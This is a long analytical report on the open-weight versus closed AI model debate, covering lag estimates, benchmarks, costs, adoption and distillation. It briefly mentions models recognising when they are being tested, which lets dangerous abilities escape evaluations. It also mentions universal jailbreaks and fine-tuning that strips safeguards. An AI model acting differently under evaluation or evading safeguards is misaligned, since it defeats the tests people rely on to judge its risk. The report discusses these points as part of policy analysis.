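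Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for its safeguards, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. It plans to make such methods hard to find and to detect attacks quickly, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. The safety case for closed models therefore depends less on preventing every failure than on responding when one happens, and users lose some privacy because of the monitoring.

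Control of the weights also helps only if the company uses it well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025, but most such measures are still voluntary.

### What each side concedes

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and about twenty other organisations signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but argue that attackers can breach closed models too, that outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures, and that relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

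Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a statement that Anthropic published three days later. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and he worries most about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He and the signatories could both be right about different dangers, because defenders can often repair a software flaw soon after they find it but can't produce and distribute a vaccine that fast.

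Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models. He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google went further and signed the letter. OpenAI had told Axios that it wanted openness within a national framework, but had not explained how that would work.

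Critics see self-interest in this. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Supporters of open models have interests too. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* points to Microsoft's cloud business, which gains when customers rent its computers to run open models. Artzi complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. These interests are a good reason to prefer measurements to either side's assurances, though they don't show who is right.

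### Judging each release by the risk it adds

A first intermediate view is that the right test for a release is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). On this view, an open model that is no better at hacking than those already available adds little danger, even if its abilities look alarming in isolation, but the first open model that is clearly better needs much closer examination.

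Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend Fable 5 in June. It argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak, so withdrawing Fable protected nobody. Amodei similarly writes that people should test whether open models carry extra risk instead of deciding in advance.

The approach has a weakness when releases come quickly. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small steps could each pass the test while the total danger grew substantially. Under this approach, a cautious developer also gets little credit for restraint if a rival has already published something similar.

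### Releasing models in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a system to deal with that problem of rivals. It points out that Anthropic flagged serious potential for misuse in its closed Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the dangers that concerned Anthropic, so the models may not have been equally risky. Still, each company applied its own standard, and no shared one existed.

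In their proposal, government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology to set danger thresholds and tests. A developer's freedom to publish would then depend on what it could show about safety:

- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- A model that crossed a threshold but was useful to science would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way.
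- Other users could work with such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these levels, which would leave most of the world without those models.

Some AI models are already available only to selected users. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early use of its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws, but doesn't give them the weights, The Next Web reports. In mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Casper and colleagues write that a period of limited access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing anything.

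Vetted downloads are the weakest part of the scheme, because weights can leak, as those of the first Llama did. Sandboxes avoid that danger, but researchers in them depend on the developer for access. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities, because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A closed lab that discovers such an ability later can still restrict the model, but a developer that has published the weights cannot, so it relies much more on the first test being right. One capable developer outside the scheme could also undo much of its benefit, and Amodei says testing would have to include China to be effective.

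### Open models as followers

Lambert predicts that open models will follow the frontier and matter most for research and wide adoption. This prediction is more about what open models are good for than about which ones developers should publish. Closed models make new tasks possible, and people pay a high price for them. When an open model can do the same task, the price falls sharply, but by then the closed labs have moved on to something more valuable.

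Researchers need models whose internals they can examine, even if better models exist. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Lambert also expects governments that want their own AI to start from open models, because they have no other affordable option.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost a sixth as much to deploy. The figures cover different dates and markets. OpenRouter attracts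 developers who compare prices and switch easily, and its rankings exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. The two findings fit Lambert's expectation that open models spread first where cost and control matter more than having the best model.

### Whether open models spread power

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024) that supporters expect too much of openness. They accept that open models can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend them, but argue that even the most open model leaves power with the few companies that own the computing power, the data and the routes to customers.

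Unlike model weights, data centres can't be copied. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that computing power is also easy to measure and withhold, and that a handful of companies control how chips are designed and made. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the same cycle as Friar, in which computing power leads to better models, more customers and more revenue, but treats it as a cause of concentrated power.

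Software gives companies influence too. Widder and his co-authors discuss PyTorch, which came from Meta, and Google's TensorFlow, the free toolkits most researchers have used to build models. When outsiders build with a company's tools, the company can easily use their work in its own products. Calling a model open can also help a company argue against regulation.

Supporters of open weights reply that a supplier has less hold over customers who can leave. The signatories of the July letter stress this point, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 illustrates it. A business that had built its product on Fable had to wait or switch to another model. If it had used downloaded weights, it could have kept running the same model on its own machines or with another cloud provider. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) adds that openness may help weaker firms learn the technology and catch up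 in the longer term.

This answers part of the critique. Users keep the model they have, and hosting companies must compete for their business, but users still depend on others for chips and for training the next model. Seger's position combines both concerns. In October 2026, three years after her paper on the dangers of release, she told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

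### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much privacy or independence is worth giving up for safety. Many depend on six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **How far behind are open-weight models?** Lambert expected six to nine months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber skills in July, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes. The shorter the lag, the less time a closed lab gains for defenders by keeping its weights private.
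2. **Why is the lag so small?** Amodei credits distillation with bringing Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. Lambert agrees that it explains much of the past but thinks it matters less now that models learn more from trial and error. If open developers rely on copying, they can follow but will struggle to lead.
3. **Does a strong model need a large company behind it?** Friar's cycle implies that it does. Lambert thinks a hundredfold fall in training costs could change this, but doesn't expect one soon.
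4. **How much does safety research gain from access to weights?** The letter's signatories believe that outside scrutiny may be one of the most important routes to safe AI. Seger and colleagues thought that closed labs could provide much of the benefit by giving selected researchers special access.
5. **Can safeguards survive when anyone can change the weights?** Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so the realistic aim is to make it laborious. Amodei sees promise in recent work on training dangerous knowledge into separate parts of a model.
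6. **How much harm have open models done?** Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by mid-2025, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. Casper and colleagues point to harm that has already happened: altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

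## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and what they cost to use

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, and on several tests R1 scored as well as o1-preview. On those tests, R1 trailed o1-preview by 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

To estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, researchers usually start by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the first closed model that reached it, and counting the days between the two releases. The result depends on which tests they use, who ran them, and the day they stop counting. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months.

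### Lag at release and lag today

Open-weight models trail closed ones by the least on the day a new open-weight model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

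In general, the lag on day d is

lag(d) = d − T(s)

where s is the best score of any open-weight model published by day d, and T(s) is the date when a closed model first reached that score. As long as s stays the same, the lag grows by a day every day. It falls only when someone publishes a better open-weight model. An average over many days is therefore longer than the lag on launch days, even if both come from the same tests.

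Launch day can mean the day a developer starts selling access to a model or the day it releases the weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which put it only 52 days behind. That date suits customers who just want to use the model, but anyone who wanted to run it privately or change it had to wait for the weights.

Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 1 December. Its score of 323 matched a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. For an organisation that will not use Chinese models, the lag at the start of December was therefore about six months rather than three.

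### The main estimates

Epoch AI's figure of four months comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. A simple average would be misleading, because some benchmarks are harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The ECI instead gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

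predicted score = σ(a(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit models' actual scores.

Epoch AI then estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model on that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It resampled its benchmark results at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months under this rule, which is generous to open models, and six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. The average gap over the same period was 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

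*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds, usually at every 5 percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold to when an open model does. Recent lags are roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't download.

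These intervals don't measure quite the same thing as Raschka's lag, because a new open model may cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. One of the intervals that Kimi K2.5 ended was about ten months long, though the model was less than ten months behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

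Two groups have measured the gap in hacking skills separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a gap of four to seven months in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October, based on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests.

| Source | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
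|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Best on each day | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | First past each threshold | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | First past each threshold | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | Several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several fields | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
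| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from training towards public tests. If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination. The model may then remember answers instead of working them out. A developer can also raise a score by training the model on tasks that closely resemble the real questions. Both can happen at closed labs too, but Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and it suspects that open-weight developers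 work harder at public ones.

Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote. PortBench measures how many hidden tests a command-line program passes after a model rewrites it in a different programming language.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
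|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the mathematics and science tests but trails it by 19 points on PortBench. Contamination can't fully explain this pattern, because ExploitBench is also public and GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as either closed model there. The mathematics test is so easy for all three models that it barely separates them, while even the best score on ExploitBench is well below the maximum.

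**Faulty hosting** can have the opposite effect, making open-weight models score lower than they should. People who run private benchmarks often send their questions to a third-party company that hosts the model and promises not to keep the data. Some of these hosts have bugs that make the model slightly worse, and a tester may not notice. This could explain part of the larger lag on private tests in *How far behind are open models?*. It can't easily explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.AI's published scores. The set-up still affected the model's scores, which were 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.AI supplies for them.

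**Self-reported scores** are another weak point, since developers choose the settings that suit their own models. The LessWrong post audited its 17 benchmarks and found only six where one independent group had run every model under comparable conditions. Four relied largely on scores submitted by developers or other outsiders. The rest had smaller problems, some of which favour closed models. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Maier (2026) warned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the model's launch figures until its weights were released.

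**Unreleased models** are missing from the table's estimates, so every estimate understates how far open models trail what closed labs have built. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If, as they assume, Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Fable 5. Adding that delay to Ergo's 175 days would give a lag of more than nine months. A fair comparison would also need the date Amazon finished training Ergo, since open developers don't release models on the day training ends either.

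The estimates of four months rely on public tests and, in Epoch AI's case, on a generous rule. For unfamiliar work, six to eight months was probably a better guess in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed that gap, but perhaps not to two months, its lag at launch. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, roughly five months before Kimi's weights were released. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits, so hacking tests may understate its general capability.

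### Why points and months don't convert

A gap in points can't be converted into months at a fixed rate, because the frontier doesn't advance steadily. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 14 points and 84 days ahead of Ergo on the Progress Index, and 31 points and 93 days behind the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The second gap was more than twice as large in points but only nine days longer.

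The gap on Artificial Analysis' other scale, the Intelligence Index, changed even more abruptly. In October, the firm said the release of K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 (佘, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, iFeng, 2026). By 4 December the model was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap in points had roughly quadrupled within six weeks, while the lag in days had less than doubled. Changes to the index could explain some of the increase, since Artificial Analysis replaces its tests between versions, but new closed models had also come out in November.

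The same is true of the ECI. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap at about 7 points and compared it to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. In May 2026 it measured a gap of 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. In the October scores o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5, and in the May scores it was less than 3 below.

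At other times the frontier barely moves. GPT-4 holds the record for the longest stay at the top of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). During that time, an open-weight model that didn't improve would have fallen further behind as measured in months, but its gap to GPT-4 in ECI points would have stayed the same.

If progress did follow a smooth curve, the conversion would be simple. Mozilla tried this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months and found that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between the best closed and open horizons is then

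2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open model can complete one of about 7 hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and in practice capability rises in jumps as new models are released.

Scores with an upper limit can also hide the gap between models. A model that rises from 90% to 99% on a test gains only nine percentage points, but its odds of success rise elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1. As two models approach 100%, the difference between their scores shrinks toward zero, even if one is still far better at harder work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that a forecast of whether the gap will shrink or widen can depend on the choice of measure. CAISI avoids part of the problem by comparing odds, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

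### Whether the lag is shrinking

The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, and the main 2026 estimates are all below 22 months. In hacking, AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both private and public benchmarks. Epoch AI's average also rose slightly, from three months for 2023 through late 2025 to four months for early 2026.

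Cloutier and colleagues divide these years into three eras and use different tests for each. They think a single line through the whole period is a mistake, because each benchmark is useful only for the models of its time. Early chatbots answered short questions, reasoning models solved hard mathematics problems, and agents now carry out long tasks with tools. At the start of each era a closed lab jumps ahead, and then others work out how it did so and catch up. In the reasoning era, an updated version of R1 matched o1-preview's results after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

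Three eras are very few points for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model marks the start of the latest era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. By that measure, the lag fell by less than a third from 8.5 months. Their figure for the reasoning era is also about twice the 130 days that Raschka gives for R1, because the original R1 was still about 12 points short on their tests.

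### Where open models are level and where they trail

Open models come closest to closed ones on work that people can quickly judge. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 appeared in July, it ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and tied with Sol in a broader ranking of text answers. Both rankings come from Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. K3 also came within half a point of Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of jobs done through a computer's command line. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 on a newer version of that test, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, though K3.1 Pro's score comes from its developer, Moonshot.

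Expert work is a weaker area for open-weight models. Mozilla cites a lead of 92 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, for Fable 5 over K3 on GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional tasks such as writing reports. That corresponds to Fable 5 winning about 63% of comparisons, so K3 would still win more than a third.

The gap between the models was much larger on very long documents. In a test that hides several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. Both models are from the first half of the year. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's visual reasoning test, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

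How a model ranks at hacking depends heavily on the length and difficulty of the task. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at turning flaws into working exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, the model matched others released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan.

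Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber tasks than its general scores would suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the newest closed models. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

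A benchmark's rules can create part of the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examined a security analysis benchmark that gave a model zero if it ran out of messages, even for steps it had already completed. The study raised the message limit and ran 19 open-weight and seven closed models under the same conditions. The two best open-weight models then matched or outscored the two strongest closed ones.

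Comparisons of group averages also need care. On a test of writing code for quantum computers, *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) reports an average score of 0.539 for six closed models and 0.314 for ten open-weight ones. The open-weight group ranges from strong to weak models, so the difference in averages doesn't measure the gap between the best models in each group. On one version of the software, where almost every model struggled, several open-weight models matched or beat some closed ones.

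Daily use may reveal weaknesses that none of these tests covers. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may be better by their tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's software around the model and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect substitute for real work.

### What a task costs

Companies charge for AI models by the token, usually with separate prices for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. The strongest open-weight model is therefore not always cheaper than closed ones. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3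 and 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase for an open model.

Price per token is a poor guide to the total cost of a task, because one model may write far more than another to do the same job. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a saving of 60%. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models elsewhere. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* found that one of the two leading open-weight models cost less than a tenth as much as the best closed ones. Among models with nearly the same score, the cost of a run differed by more than a factor of ten.

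Closed models have also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, the science test. That price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones. Closed models also had one sudden price drop that open models did not, which the study suggests may reflect competition rather than better technology. If open models are part of that competition, they also benefit people who never use them.

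### What hardware the models need

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, the kind Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. The model uses only a small share of its weights for each token, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may use different ones. The chips must also hold the text the model is working on, which can be up to a million tokens long.

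At the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed, renting 35 chips all year costs about $613,000. The same money would buy roughly 61 billion output tokens from Moonshot. Running the model privately makes financial sense only for an organisation that keeps the chips busy. Others may still want to run it privately for secrecy or control. They can also pay a hosting company, which spreads the cost of the chips over many customers.

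Far more people can run smaller models, but those models perform worse. In Mozilla's figures for September, the best model that fits on one server was ten points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match or beat the frontier of a year earlier. That is enough for many jobs. A programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models?* can use Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B, a small open-weight model, because having to supervise it closely helps the programmer keep understanding the code.

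### Who uses open models, and for what

Eight of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had ranked first by number of requests for 51 weeks. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day that month. Cloutier and colleagues put this at twice the volume that OpenAI sold to developers at the end of March, but the dates are almost five months apart, and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT. Customers seem willing to switch back to closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where the share of open models rose and fell with their relative price and capability.

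In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But projects with open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so its claim that open models have "caught up" on capability and price calls for some caution. The production finding is easier to believe because it counts against Mozilla's cause.

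Mozilla blames the tools for running open models rather than the models. Only 17% of the developers complained that performance was not good enough, while 24% mentioned maintenance and updates, 23% the difficulty of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Mozilla also says the problem is "tooling, not budget", which fits its figures less well, because the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Better evidence for this claim is that people who had given up on open models mentioned cost about as often as people who still used them, but mentioned operational trouble more often.

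The makers of closed models usually run the servers and offer security audits, terms that meet American health-privacy law, and promises not to keep customers' data. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep patients' records on its own machines, but it needs staff who can secure, update and repair the system.

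## Why open-weight models stay close but do not lead

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only about six months behind closed models.

Open models may stay close partly because capability rises slowly with computing power. Lambert, who did not expect them to stay so close, suggests that performance may follow the logarithm of compute. If so, going from 1 to 10 units of compute brings the same improvement as going from 10 to 100. A lab with ten times the compute of its rivals would then have the same lead in performance, however much they all spend.

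A lab with less computing power can also try to use it more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI points out that any of these narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps labs with more computing power. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap between them stays the same.

### Inventing better methods

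DeepSeek has invented some well-known ways to save computing power. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, does without the second model that older methods used to judge progress. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. A small lab also loses less money when a training run fails, so it can take the risk of trying an untested design.

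But labs find most new methods through experiments, which need computing power too. The value of some methods also becomes clear only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Mixture of experts might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A lab that could do only the small run might reasonably drop the idea.

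Richer labs can also hire more of the best researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for China's lower prices. Epoch AI therefore thinks that invention favours the richer labs, if it favours anyone. The record supports that view, since Google and OpenAI introduced modern language models built on the Transformer design, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models.

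### Copying other labs' methods

A lab that copies a method doesn't have to repeat the experiments that failed along the way. Reasoning models are the clearest example. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI had left clues to its approach before it released o1-preview in September 2024. It had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired the researcher Noam Brown. By the middle of that year, every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. After o1-preview showed how well this worked, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

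Epoch AI gives an older example from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and at first outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which used about half the computing power and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Secrets also spread through conversation. Lambert says people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss their labs' latest technical secrets with friends. Other researchers take what they know to a new employer. Both probably help the leading American labs most, since so many of them are in the same area.

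Closed labs also copy, and open-weight developers make this easy by publishing detailed reports. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Copying probably still helps followers a little more, because a frontier lab has less to learn from the labs behind it.

Copying also takes time. Even if a lab knew on release day exactly what a rival had done, it might need three months for a new training run, during which the rival would make further progress. In practice, followers have to work out much of the method themselves. MiniMax and Z.AI still use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying gave them the whole method. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. The delay also helps explain why followers seldom take the lead, because a lab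 that waits for proof that a method works starts its training run after the leader has finished one.

### How much a model can learn from a stronger one

Distillation more clearly favours followers, because the lab with the strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 give some idea of how much a student model can learn. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and used them to train Qwen models of several sizes. The table gives their scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition; MATH, a collection of competition problems; and GPQA, a science test.

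| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student model matched its teacher, R1, on AIME, GPQA or MATH. The 32-billion-weight student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. R1 is much larger in total, but it uses only a small share of its weights for any one token. The 14-billion-weight student scored at most three points below the 32-billion-weight one on any test, but scores fell quickly at smaller sizes. The smallest model scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Its MATH score held up much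 better, so a developer who reported only that test could make the model look close to R1.

How much compute distillation saves also depends on the test. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than other models to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score.

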